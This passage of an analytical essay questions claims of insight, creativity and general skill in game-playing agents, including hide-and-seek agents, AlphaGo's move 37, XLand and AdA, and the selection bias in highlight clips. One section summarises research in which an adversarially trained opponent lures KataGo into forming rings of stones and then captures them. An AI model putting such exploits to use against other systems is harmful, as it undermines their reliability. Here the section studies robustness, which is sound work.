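Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist then at the University of Stuttgart, raised an open question in Quanta Magazine: does such work aim to reproduce evolution's ability to fit an agent to one niche, or the ability of humans and higher animals to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot? Baker and colleagues had a partial answer, because they had given their agents five transfer tests. These used the same kinds of objects and actions as hide-and-seek but gave a single agent a new task.

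In Object Counting, the agent can't move and watches six boxes slide left or right until they disappear behind a wall. The researchers froze the agent's network and trained a second, small network to predict from the agent's memory how many boxes had gone each way. The test is meant to show whether the agent keeps track of objects it can no longer see.

Two tests combine memory with navigation. In Lock and Return, the agent has to find a box in one of six rooms, lock it and return to where it started. Sequential Lock has four boxes spread over three rooms without doors. The agent has to discover the order in which the boxes can be locked and use ramps to move between rooms.

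The last two involve moving boxes. In Construction from Blueprint, the agent places boxes on one to four marked sites. In Shelter Construction, the test closest to what the videos seemed to show, it has to enclose a cylinder in boxes. A hundred rays run from the walls of the room towards the cylinder, and at every step the agent loses a small amount of reward for each ray that reaches the cylinder.

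The researchers trained their hide-and-seek agents further on each task, except in Object Counting, where they kept the network frozen. They compared these agents with two baselines. One started from random weights. The other had first trained alone, with no opponent, and earned a curiosity reward of 0.1/√N when it reached a situation for the Nth time. This reward fell from 0.1 on the first visit to 0.01 on the hundredth, so the agent kept moving boxes into new positions.

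| Test | Agents that had played hide-and-seek |
|---|---|
| Lock and Return | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential Lock | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Construction from Blueprint | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Object Counting | Slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents |
| Shelter Construction | Same final reward as agents trained from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

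These are averages over three seeds, or six for Construction from Blueprint, where results varied more. With so few runs, the small differences are weak evidence either way. But an agent that had learned a general shelter-building skill should have had a large head start at Shelter Construction, and there was no sign of one.

Baker and colleagues also saved the network at each of the six phases and tested all six versions. On Lock and Return, the agents improved with every phase, and those from the last phase did 20% better than those from the first. On the two tests that involve moving boxes, first-phase agents, which could only run and chase, did about as well as agents that had learned to build forts, use ramps and surf. So whatever helped with Construction from Blueprint was probably present before the agents showed any of the behaviour that people called tool use.

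Object Counting showed the opposite pattern. Agents from the first phase did much better than the baselines, but further training removed that advantage in all later versions. A plausible explanation is that tracking objects behind walls matters more while the game is about running and chasing than it does once the hiders sit in a locked fort. If so, the network kept the ability only while it earned reward, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that hide-and-seek gradually builds a general understanding of objects.

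### Latent skill or no general skill

In its announcement, OpenAI explained the result for shelters by writing that "from viewing its behavior, we know [the agent] has the latent skill" to move objects precisely and build shelter, but that it can't use this skill in other contexts after a small amount of further training. Baker and colleagues suggest that the skills are "entangled", meaning that the network has mixed them up with the circumstances of hide-and-seek, which makes them hard to reuse. On this view, the agents did better at some tests because they could reuse what they had learned about representing objects and space, whereas the other tests required them to reuse whole skills.

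This may be true, but the researchers offer it as a conjecture and don't test it. It's also hard to distinguish from the explanation that the agents had no separate skill of building shelters, only a large set of habits that produce shelters in one game. To support the conjecture, someone would have to find the entangled skill in the network, for example by identifying activity that controls where boxes go and showing that it can guide construction in a new task.

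The failure doesn't prove that the agents knew nothing about shelters that would carry over to a slightly different game. Before the further training, the researchers randomised the weights of the network's final dense layer, which may have cut the connection between recognising a situation and acting on it. The task also differed from hide-and-seek. The agent worked alone in an empty room and had to enclose a cylinder instead of itself, whereas many of the forts in the game used walls. The agents' skill may have depended on those walls. In the experiments with less variety, agents on teams of one never reached the stage of using ramps when there were no walls. Still, whatever the agents knew gave them no advantage over a beginner at a task that looks the same to a human viewer.

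Researchers who study animals would regard tests of this kind as the main experiment. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals*, Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues argue that human common sense rests on capacities for dealing with objects, space and causes, that many other animals share these capacities, and that researchers in animal cognition already have many ways to test them. Most of the same team had released a simulated world for such tests in the month of OpenAI's announcement, described in *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019). Some of its tasks require an agent to move objects to reach a new area, much as the seekers did with ramps. To test whether a seeker understands ramps, researchers would give it a problem that a ramp can solve but that never came up in hide-and-seek.

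### The same behaviour from a different source

In October 2026, the company MirroS reported that agents based on foundation models had learned to build shelters and use ramps within a handful of games of hide-and-seek. Foundation models are large networks that have already trained on vast amounts of general data. According to its technical report, *AgentGarten* (2026), the agents played from rendered images. After each round, they reviewed their failures and wrote what they had learned in a "playbook" for the next round's agents. The report compares their four rounds of learning with the millions that conventional reinforcement learning needed.

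That comparison leaves out everything the models had learned beforehand. MirroS itself attributes the speed to the agents' existing knowledge of space and tools, which the game let them apply. OpenAI's agents started from random weights, so prior knowledge can't explain their use of ramps. For the newer agents, it is the first explanation to consider. A viewer couldn't tell which kind of agent was playing from a video of a seeker climbing a ramp into a fort.

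## AlphaGo's move 37: was it insight?

Unlike the hide-and-seek agents, which may or may not have learned to predict their opponents, AlphaGo certainly examined possible continuations before it moved, because DeepMind's engineers had written a search procedure into it. The dispute over move 37 is about whether that search amounts to "insight", "creativity" or "understanding".

### A stone on the fifth line

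In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Each player tries to surround more territory than the other. A stone on the third line from the edge is traditionally thought to secure territory along the side, while a stone on the fourth gives up some of that territory for influence over the centre.

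On 10 March 2016, AlphaGo played Black in the second of five games against Lee Sedol. At move 37, it left a group of its stones in the lower half of the board and played on the right, diagonally next to a single white stone on the fourth line. This move, called a shoulder hit, pushes the opponent's stone towards the edge. The attacker gains strength in the centre, while the opponent gains territory along the edge. Shoulder hits are common against stones on the third line. Playing one from the fifth line gives the opponent a wider strip of territory, more than players were conventionally taught to concede.

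Michael Redmond, a professional player commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently suspecting someone had relayed the move wrongly. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes a Wired report in which Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to an earlier AlphaGo, called move 37 "not a human move".

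The praise soon went further. On Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, Lee recalls that he thought the program merely calculated probabilities until he saw this move: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Another Wired passage, reprinted in The Loop's *What the AI behind AlphaGo can teach us about being human* (2017), calls it the moment when AlphaGo "proved it understands, or at least appears to mimic understanding". David Silver, who led the project, also called the move creative in MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), and said that it had surprised the program's makers too. Hassabis (2026), DeepMind's chief executive, still calls it creative in *From games to biology and beyond*, and says it showed "incredible foresight" because about a hundred moves later the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

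The claims made about move 37 need different evidence. Knowledge of Go is enough to judge whether the move was new and good. Evidence of foresight has to come from how AlphaGo chose it, and evidence of understanding from what the program would do in other positions. Lee (2024) argues in *8 years later* that Go has so many possible boards that AlphaGo "has to be creative, not just calculative". The number of boards does not show this, because a program that cannot check every continuation can still calculate selectively, as AlphaGo does.

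### How AlphaGo chose its moves

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat Fan Hui in October 2015. The version that played Lee worked in much the same way but had larger networks.

AlphaGo's policy network gives every legal move a probability. The researchers first trained this network to imitate people, using 28.4 million positions from games between strong players on KGS, an online Go server. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time. They then trained a copy by reinforcement learning, having it play earlier versions of itself and making the winning side's moves more probable. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original and beat the Go program Pachi without using any search.

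The network trained to imitate human players guided the search better than the stronger network trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose a varied range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. Reinforcement learning shaped the search mainly through the value network, which estimates who will win from a position. The researchers trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. When they had used many positions from the same human games, the network had memorised the results instead of learning to judge new positions.

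The search builds a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations from the current position. At each position s already in the tree, a simulation follows the move a with the highest score

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) = c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the imitator's probability for the move, called its prior. N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, N(s, a) is the number that took the move, and c sets how much the search explores. The exploration term u is large for moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as visits accumulate.

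When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position there in two ways. The value network gives an estimate v. A rollout then plays the game to the end with a much faster and cruder policy, which predicts human moves only 24% of the time, and returns z = 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The program combines them as

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

and uses the result to update the averages of all the moves that led there. With λ = 0.5, this mixture won at least 95% of its games against variants that weighted the two differently. After the last simulation, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, not the one with the highest average, because a few lucky simulations can distort an average. If the two disagree, it searches for longer.

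### How search can promote an unlikely move

Suppose AlphaGo has a conventional move A with a prior of 0.5 and an odd move B with a prior of 0.0001. Every simulation of A returns 0.10, every simulation of B returns 0.20, and c is 5. An untried move starts with Q = 0, and we can ignore all other moves.

| Simulations so far | Visits to A | Visits to B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
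| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.050 |
| 49,500 | 49,500 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 49,501 | 49,500 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
| 100,000 | 49,500 | 50,500 | 0.116 | 0.200 |

For a long time the search doesn't simulate B. B's score rises only because √N(s) grows, and it overtakes A's at about 49,500 simulations. The first simulation of B then returns 0.20, which is better than anything A has produced, so the following simulations all go to B. After 100,000 simulations B has the most visits and AlphaGo plays it. If the search had stopped after 40,000 simulations, AlphaGo would have played A without trying B once. If B's prior had been 1%, its first simulation would have come after about 66 simulations.

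Counts of this size are realistic. Silver and colleagues report about 1,000 rollouts per second on each processor thread, and the version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines used 1,202 processors.

The example also shows how much the search depends on the evaluation. If the first simulation of B had returned −0.10, the search would not have tried the move again until about simulation 660,000. So AlphaGo can override human habit only if its value network and rollouts give an unusual move a good score fairly early in the search. Those evaluations come from enormous numbers of earlier games, and the search merely applies them to a move that the imitator would not have chosen.

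Explaining why AlphaGo chose move 37 would require the same kind of breakdown that Silver and colleagues published for a position from an informal game against Fan Hui. For the candidate moves, that breakdown shows the value network's direct estimate, the separate averages from the value network and from rollouts, the prior, and the share of visits. If the value network already rated move 37 highest before any search, learned judgement deserves most of the credit, but if the move rose only after many simulations, looking ahead mattered more.

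### One in ten thousand

After the match, Google wrote that the move had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, attributes the number to AlphaGo's own calculations. In the program that Silver and colleagues describe, the imitating policy network predicts human moves, so the number almost certainly comes from that network.

It is therefore an estimate of how likely the move was from the kind of player the network learned from, those ranked 6 to 9 dan on KGS. Halina calls these players professionals, but KGS is a public server, and more than a third of the games gave the weaker player a head start. A professional of Lee's class, playing in a widely watched match, might have been more or less likely to make the move.

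It is also unclear how accurate the estimate is. The network predicts the right move 57% of the time, but that is little evidence that it can tell a chance of one in 10,000 from one in 1,000. The researchers could check this with the million positions they had set aside for testing. If the network gave 100 moves in each position a probability of one in 10,000, and those estimates were accurate, people should have played about 10,000 of those moves. AlphaGo also rescales the network's probabilities before using them in the search, and neither Google nor Fan Hui specifies whether the published number came before or after that step.

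Even if the one-in-10,000 figure were accurate, it would be less remarkable than it sounds. There were about 325 empty points on the board, and most legal moves in most positions are pointless. Suppose that 200 of them each had a probability of one in 10,000. Their combined probability would be 2%, so a player who made 100 moves in such positions would play about two of these unlikely moves. Nearly all such moves would be mistakes, so a tiny prior shows only that a move is unusual.

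Google DeepMind now gives the move a one in 10,000 chance of "being used", without mentioning humans. A reader could easily take this as the chance that AlphaGo would play the move, which is a different quantity that depends on the whole search.

Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that a second AlphaGo, retrained from scratch, might not have played the move, because training involves so much randomness. Bailey offers an argument rather than an experiment, but the match did feature only one trained program. The best evidence that the move was more than a quirk of that program comes from an independent program.

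### A good move among several

KataGo is a freely available Go program, much stronger than any human, that learned by playing against itself. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made another exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit, which supports the view that AlphaGo had found a sound move. At the time of the match, the Go programmer Anders Kierulf gave a practical reason for the move in *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016). The shoulder hit made sense of some odd-looking earlier moves, and he counted ten points of territory that AlphaGo eventually gained in the area.

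KataGo's main developer gave a less enthusiastic assessment of move 37 in an online forum. One of the program's recent networks assigns the move a probability of about 25% before any search. The evaluation of the game hardly changes through that move and the next few. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about equally good. The developer thinks that top professionals find similar moves by intuition, and that other computer innovations have since influenced professional play far more.

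This is a forum comment about a different program, not a published study of AlphaGo. But the developer has spent years looking at such analyses, and anyone can download KataGo and repeat this one. KataGo's 25% doesn't contradict AlphaGo's one in 10,000, because AlphaGo's network predicts what people would play, while KataGo's learned to predict the results of KataGo's own searches. As it learned to propose the moves those searches favoured, KataGo's network may have come to suggest immediately a move that AlphaGo needed a search to find.

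If the developer is right, Hassabis's description of the move as decisive is hard to defend. According to the American Go E-Journal, Hassabis said after the game that AlphaGo had been confident of winning from about the midpoint, when professional commentators still couldn't tell who was ahead. This shows that AlphaGo's evaluations were good, but not that move 37 decided the game.

AlphaGo could have learned that Black tends to win after the shoulder hit without predicting what the stone would be doing a hundred moves later. Its rollouts reach the end of the game, so in a sense each simulation looks more than a hundred moves ahead, but crude policies choose those moves and the program uses only the result. A stone near the centre will probably help in some later fight, and people who know how the game ended will notice the fight where it helped. One could test whether AlphaGo foresaw the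 stone's role by letting it finish the game many times from the position after move 37. If the stone helped in a different way each time, AlphaGo had placed it well without foreseeing its particular use.

DeepMind has provided some material for such questions. In September 2016 it released commentaries by Fan Hui and two other professionals on all five games, which include the program's real-time assessments, according to the American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (2016).

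### The same odds in game 4

Three days later, with AlphaGo leading 3–0, Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones at move 78 of game 4, a move that Google also rated at one in 10,000. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) recounts that AlphaGo then played so badly that Silver cancelled the next day's sightseeing until the team had found out whether the program was hallucinating. They looked for a bug and found none. One of them, Ioannis Antonoglou, later wrote that the bug was Lee's move. Physics Today's *AlphaGo AI wins contest against Go world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) attributes Lee's only win partly to AlphaGo's poor moves.

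AlphaGo's search may have missed Lee's wedge at move 78 for the same reason it was slow to find unusual moves of its own. The search also has to consider the opponent's replies, and it takes their priors from the same imitating network. In the worked example, a move with a prior of one in 10,000 got its first simulation only after the search had passed through the position 49,500 times. Far fewer simulations reach any particular position several moves ahead than pass through the current one, so the wedge could easily have gone unexamined until Lee played it.

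This doesn't explain what AlphaGo did next. Once the stone was on the board, every simulation started from the new position, and the program still chose bad moves. Its evaluations must have been wrong, or the search failed to find the sequences that would have corrected them. KataGo's developer says that programs of this kind judge calm positions with many reasonable moves better than any human, but are comparatively weak at long, sharp sequences in which one wrong step is fatal. That pattern fits both games, since move 37 was played in a calm position and the fight after move 78 was sharp.

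AlphaGo's good and bad surprises looked much the same to spectators at first. Commentators initially took move 37 for a mistake, and many would probably have kept that view if AlphaGo had lost game 2. To find out how often its surprising moves are good, researchers could go through all its moves in the five games, list those to which the policy network gave a chance of one in 10,000 or less, and have a stronger program score them. The list would include any surprising errors, which admirers of move 37 seldom mention.

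### Simulation without general knowledge

Halina asks whether AlphaGo solves problems in the way psychologists mean when they credit an animal with insight, rather than relying on surprise. Her standard example is a raven that finds food dangling on a long string below its perch. On its first trial, one bird pecked at the string a few times, then pulled up a length, held it down with its foot and reached for the next. It repeated this sequence at least five more times without error until it had the food. Those who see insight here suppose that the raven had run through the actions mentally before it started, but others explain the result differently.

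Two abilities recur in such accounts. One is planning by simulation, which lets an animal discard a bad idea without trying it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls creatures that can do this "Popperian", after Karl Popper, because their hypotheses can fail without harming them. The other is knowledge of general properties, such as rigidity or weight, that apply far beyond the situation where the animal learned them. A person who knows that a box of drawing pins is rigid can see that it would also make a shelf for a candle. People often miss this solution because they think of the box only as a container.

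Halina argues that AlphaGo has the first ability. Its search tries out moves in a simulated game before choosing one, and can reject a move because of where it leads. It also examines moves that training never reinforced. She describes the prior as the probability that a move will lead to a win, but in the published design it predicts what a human would play. This makes her point stronger, because a search that promotes move 37 is then departing from what the program learned from human play.

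She argues that AlphaGo lacks the second ability. Its networks take in a 19-by-19 board and a fixed set of features, and everything they learned concerns Go under one set of rules. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corners earns extra points. A human can take this into account at once, but AlphaGo cannot successfully play such variants. AlphaZero, a successor that also plays chess and the Japanese game shogi, has to learn each game separately and can't use what it learned in one to play another. Silver told MIT Technology Review that people don't need another 2,000 years of practice when someone changes the rules. Halina therefore concludes that AlphaGo lacks the kind of insight found in humans and other animals.

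A reader need not accept both criteria. Changing the rules is a reasonable test even for someone who cares only about Go, because it can show whether the player knows why a move is good or only that such moves have tended to win. But one could object that it is unfair to expect a program to know about anything besides Go, since a Go master's insights also rest on knowledge of Go.

Running AlphaGo's rollouts and value network separately could make this test more informative. If engineers gave the search the Tibetan scoring rule, the rollouts would immediately count the extra points, while the value network would still judge positions by the old rules. Silver and colleagues could already run AlphaGo with either one alone. If only the rollout version began to aim for the corners, the program's flexibility would come from the procedure its engineers wrote, not from what its networks had learned.

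It is also difficult to call the search insight at all. The definition that Halina quotes requires a complete solution to emerge suddenly, without trial and error. AlphaGo's preference for a move builds up over thousands of simulated trials, many of which fail. Halina can reply that "trial and error" refers to attempts in the real world, and that these trials take place inside the program, just as the raven's are supposed to take place in its head. But the preference still forms gradually, and a shoulder hit early in a long game is not a complete solution by itself. Move 37 therefore falls short of the strict definition even if one ignores the limits of AlphaGo's knowledge. "Planning" is a better word for the process, provided we add that engineers designed it. A different kind of evidence is needed for networks that seem to plan without a built-in search.

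### Creative by what standard?

Halina nevertheless calls AlphaGo creative. She uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's definition, under which an idea is creative if it is new, surprising and valuable, regardless of how it arises. Move 37 surprised nearly everyone and was at least as good as the alternatives. Whether it was new depends on how narrowly one describes it, since shoulder hits are common and only the height and timing of this one were unusual.

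Boden also distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in a new way. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an established way of thinking, as a composer might within the rules of the fugue. Transformational creativity changes the way of thinking itself, and people have traditionally considered it out of reach for computers. Halina argues that AlphaGo achieved it, because it overturned principles that Go players had trusted for generations.

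Her case rests on much more than one move. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes a game in which the program played six stones in a row along the second line, which an old saying associates with defeat, and still won. AlphaGo also invaded corners early but left out the follow-up moves that gave the opponent too much influence. At least one professional had already tried this kind of invasion in an official game, and the Korean professional Kim Jiseok won a tournament game in which he played another of AlphaGo's sequences. Zhou Ruiyang, a world champion, said players now felt that no move was impossible.

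Boden defines a conceptual space as a disciplined way of thinking that a social group knows and values, so the evidence for transformation is a change in what human players do. By this standard AlphaGo's play was transformational, whatever went on inside the program. A crude program that found the same moves by exhaustive calculation would have transformed Go just as much. Move 37 alone seems closer to exploration, since it put a known shape in an unusual place.

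Halina also suggests why humans had missed such moves. Proverbs about the second and third lines help people learn and remember, but they can also fix a player's view of what a move is for, much as people see the box of pins only as a container. AlphaGo played tens of millions of games against itself and could discover exceptions to the proverbs. Fan Hui goes further, describing its decisions as free of human tradition and teaching. But the article he wrote with Baker notes that AlphaGo originally trained on human games and usually follows the standard corner sequences.

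Hassabis sets a stricter standard than Boden's definition. In the anniversary essay where he praises move 37, he writes that true invention would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go, not just a new strategy for playing it.

### Rings that KataGo fails to protect

If AlphaGo understands Go, that should show in more than its best moves. Anyone who understands the game knows that a group of stones is in danger when the opponent is close to filling the last empty points around it. A program that regularly failed to detect this would lack a basic part of that understanding, however well it played otherwise.

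KataGo had a weakness of this kind. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) used reinforcement learning to train an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent did not play Go well in general, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that made KataGo superhuman. Its most important method was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surround it. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Human experts learned the method from the recorded games and used it to beat superhuman programs without computer help.

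The success of the attack on KataGo counts strongly against inferring a general grasp of Go from brilliant play. Counting the empty points around a group is elementary, and the network had seen groups of nearly every shape in its millions of training games. A plausible explanation for the failure is that the network had learned to recognise safe groups by features that usually go with safety, and that ring-shaped groups have those features without being safe. Letting KataGo search for longer made the attack less successful but did not stop it.

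Defenders of the program can fairly point out that humans have blind spots too, and that nobody trains an opponent for millions of games to find Lee Sedol's. But a human who lost to the trick a few times would learn to watch for rings. The closest equivalent for a program is further training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of KataGo trained on examples of the attack, and others trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence. These defences stopped some known attacks, but newly trained opponents still beat every version, mostly with other forms of the ring.

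The type of network is another possible explanation for the fault, but at most a partial one. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and might have trouble following a group all the way round a circle. But Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and it was vulnerable as well.

One can accept the weakness and still speak of understanding, if understanding comes in degrees. KataGo still judges ordinary positions better than any human, and its failure to protect rings of stones doesn't make AlphaGo's shoulder hit a worse move. But saying that a program understands Go in this sense no longer gives us reason to predict that it will play well in unfamiliar positions, as most people would expect of a player who understands the game.

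DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outside researchers have not been able to try the attack on it. The attack also won some games against other superhuman programs that it had not trained against, which suggests that the weakness is not unique to KataGo. AlphaGo may have been less vulnerable in one respect, because its rollouts played games to the end and would sometimes have captured the ring, lowering the program's estimate of its chances.

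## Selected episodes and highlight videos

AlphaGo made hundreds of moves in its five games against Lee, and people picked out move 37 afterwards. DeepMind's Breakout video, OpenAI's hide-and-seek clips and the passage of a language model's reasoning that DeepSeek published as an "aha moment" are also selections. A selected episode proves that a behavior occurred once, and how much more it shows depends on how many episodes it was chosen from.

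Suppose an agent throws objects around at random, and in 1% of episodes one of them happens to form a ramp. The chance of at least one ramp in 300 episodes is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. On average there will be three, enough for a short video.

A skilled agent might build a ramp in half of its episodes, while another builds one by luck in 1% of them. If researchers film one episode, chosen in advance, it is 50 times as likely to show a ramp with the skilled agent as with the lucky one. If they instead search 300 episodes for a ramp to publish, they are almost certain to find one with the skilled agent and have a 95% chance of finding one with the lucky agent. The published clip is then only about 1.05 times as likely with the skilled agent. Counting the ramps would distinguish the two, because the skilled agent would build about 150 in 300 episodes and the lucky one about 3.

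People looking for highlights seldom decide in advance which behaviour they want to see, which makes them even more likely to find something impressive. If any of 20 behaviours would impress them, and each occurs by chance in one episode out of 1,000, the probability that at least one appears in 300 episodes is above 99%.

Even a fair sample of episodes can mislead readers about a training method if researchers have selected the agent. Suppose a strategy develops in one training run out of 20 on average. A laboratory that trains 20 agents from different seeds has a 64% chance of getting at least one that uses the strategy, and that agent may use it in every filmed episode. The video would be poor evidence of what the training method usually produces, even though it shows accurately how this agent behaves.

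Researchers also select which tasks to show, and an agent that fails most unfamiliar tasks can look versatile in a video of the ones it solves. Finally, they select how to interpret the agent's behavior. An agent that moves blocks around until its goal is met could be "experimenting" or just fidgeting, and unless someone has specified beforehand what would count as experimenting, that more flattering description will usually fit.

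### A ramp in XLand

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on millions of automatically generated tasks in XLand, a simulated 3D world. The agent sees the world from its own position and receives a coded goal, such as being near a purple pyramid. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and the agent earns one point for each step in which the goal is met. Its policy never receives the reward as an input. The DeepMind researchers tested the agents on generated tasks and on 42 tasks they had written by hand, none of which were used in training.

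The paper labels one episode "Tool use". The purple pyramid is on an upper floor that no ramp leads to, a situation the agent never encountered in training. The agent circles a block and starts throwing objects around. About five seconds in, a slab lands with one end on the upper floor. The agent fixes it in place with a gadget that freezes objects for five seconds, then walks up it to the pyramid. The agent's value estimate jumps once the slab is in place, which the researchers took to suggest that the agent "understands that it has found a solution".

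The researchers were more cautious about the throwing. They wrote that the agent might be searching for a hidden ramp, or might have a habit of moving objects around when it doesn't know what to do. DeepMind's public announcement, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), mentioned "glimpses of tool use" and included three clips of agents reaching the pyramid in different ways. It acknowledged that such behaviours "often appear to be accidental", but added that they occur consistently, without giving a count.

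According to the paper's table of hand-written tasks, the agent earned some reward on 36 of the 42, but none on "Tool Use Climb 1", in which it must use objects to reach a higher floor. A forum post, *Did they or didn't they learn tool use?*, pointed out that this conflicts with the videos and asked whether DeepMind had cherry-picked them. The post also suggested a misprint, since a bar chart in the announcement appears to show some reward for tool use. A misprint is plausible, because the table also contradicts the paper's text. According to the text, agents fall into the chasm when they have to bridge a gap, but the table shows that they earned reward on the easier of two gap tasks. Swapping the table's marks for that task and "Tool Use Climb 1" would resolve both contradictions.

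Even a corrected table would show only that the agent succeeded at least once. An average reward wouldn't show how often it succeeded either, because an agent could average 80 points by reaching the pyramid late in every episode or by reaching it early in a tenth of them.

An "accidental" result can also happen "consistently". Suppose an agent throws an object every three seconds, or 40 times in a two-minute episode. If each throw has a 2% chance of producing a usable ramp, the agent will get at least one in 55% of episodes without aiming. So the success rate needs a baseline, such as the rate for a program that throws the same objects at random and climbs whatever it can.

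The agent's use of the freezing gadget is more revealing than the throw. Researchers could compare how often the agent freezes a slab leaning against the ledge with how often it freezes one lying elsewhere. If the rates are similar, the freeze was also luck. If the agent mostly freezes slabs that would make good ramps, it is responding to their usefulness. That still wouldn't show it had set out to build a ramp, because ramps are common in the training worlds and the agent had learned to value positions near them.

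Stooke and colleagues reported that the agent could not build several ramps in a row to climb several floors, or lead a player that was following it to a particular floor. DeepMind's results video, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), shows a single agent throughout, so DeepMind did not pick a different agent for each clip. But of the video's 11 titled segments, one is called "Build Ramp" and none is named after the gap or following tasks. The agent also came from repeated selection, since the researchers trained five generations of agents and chose the best of each to teach the next.

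The paper's broader claims have better support. The final agent earned some reward on 95% of 11,746 generated test tasks, and the researchers judged the rest impossible even for people. This measure counts one rewarded step out of 900 as success, but the agent also averaged 585 points on the hand-written tasks, where the upper limit is 900. These results show wide competence but not how the agent achieves it.

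### "Experimentation" and "changing its mind"

In another episode, the agent has to place a purple cube near a black cube and a yellow cube while keeping those two apart. It shuffles the cubes for most of a minute, happens on a correct arrangement and then leaves them alone. Stooke and colleagues described this behavior as experimentation and suggested that it could be a general fallback when the agent can't solve a task directly.

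Training offers a simpler explanation for the shuffling. In the first two generations, the researchers rewarded agents for reaching a goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again. They introduced this "self reward-play" because agents otherwise explored too little. Later generations started by imitating earlier ones, so they could have inherited a habit of moving things around.

The stopping is harder to explain as fidgeting, because the agent must somehow distinguish a correct arrangement from an incorrect one. Evidence for this comes from more than one episode. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity in 180,000 game states and could tell from it, with at least 80% balanced accuracy, whether the goal was currently met. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for the two kinds of state, so guessing would score 50%. But the network had also been trained to predict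 which of the goal's relations currently held, which required much of the same information. To show that the agent uses this information to decide when to stop, the researchers could compare how often it disturbs correct arrangements with how often it disturbs nearly correct ones.

The third case, captioned as an agent "changing its mind", has a more direct explanation. The agent could earn reward in three ways and was heading for one of them when a yellow sphere came into view. It then switched to a goal that involved the sphere. The researchers wrote that this hinted at "intentional decisions", but they had built the network to calculate a value for each option and favour the highest. The agent did evaluate its options, and AlphaGo did search, but engineers had designed both procedures.

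A systematic test of flexibility fits the same explanation. In 500 tasks, the researchers changed the agent's goal partway through an episode, which never happened in training. The agent did almost as well as one starting afresh with the new goal. In the appendix, they say the position of the goal-processing module is arguably responsible for this ability.

### Does AdA test hypotheses?

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team extended XLand in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) so that objects can react with each other. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they touch, and the agent may have to discover this. An episode consists of several trials of the same task. The world resets between trials, but the agent, called AdA, keeps its memory, so it can improve without any change to its weights.

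The paper's opening figure shows example trajectories from one task, with the stages labelled exploration, success and refinement. AdA also adapted on a similar timescale to trained human players, which supports the claim that it learns quickly within an episode. The abstract makes the stronger claim that AdA shows "hypothesis-driven exploration". But AdA may instead try combinations until something earns reward and then repeat whatever worked, which would produce the same sequence of stages.

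XLand's rules could be used to separate the two. The designers can hide an object's identity by replacing it with a number in every rule that mentions it. Suppose that two rules both involve hidden object 1, and that AdA triggers the first by accident with a black cube. An agent that draws conclusions from its experiments should infer that object 1 is the black cube and trigger the second rule at the first attempt, whereas an agent that repeats successful actions and otherwise searches would often try the wrong object first. Counting successful first attempts over many such tasks would give better evidence of whether AdA forms hypotheses than any single trajectory.

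### Summaries that pick the extremes

Some computer scientists have automated the choice of clips. Their aim is to help people understand an agent without watching thousands of episodes. As *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) explains, a policy summary is a set of k short trajectories, and the problem is which k to show. The best-known method is HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives its formula for the importance of a state:

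I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum are over the available actions. While the agent plays, the program keeps a list of the most important states so far, and replaces the least important one whenever a new state scores higher. It then shows each state on the list together with the moments around it.

In an invented Ms. Pac-Man example, the agent is in an empty corridor where going left is worth 50 and going right 49, so the importance is 1. Next to a ghost, fleeing is worth 50 and walking into the ghost is worth 5, so the importance is 45. Even if the agent spends 99% of its time in empty corridors, a five-clip summary chosen by importance will probably show only ghost encounters, and viewers could not estimate from it how the agent usually behaves. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* notes that such measures tend to highlight extreme behaviour, which is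 useful where mistakes have serious consequences.

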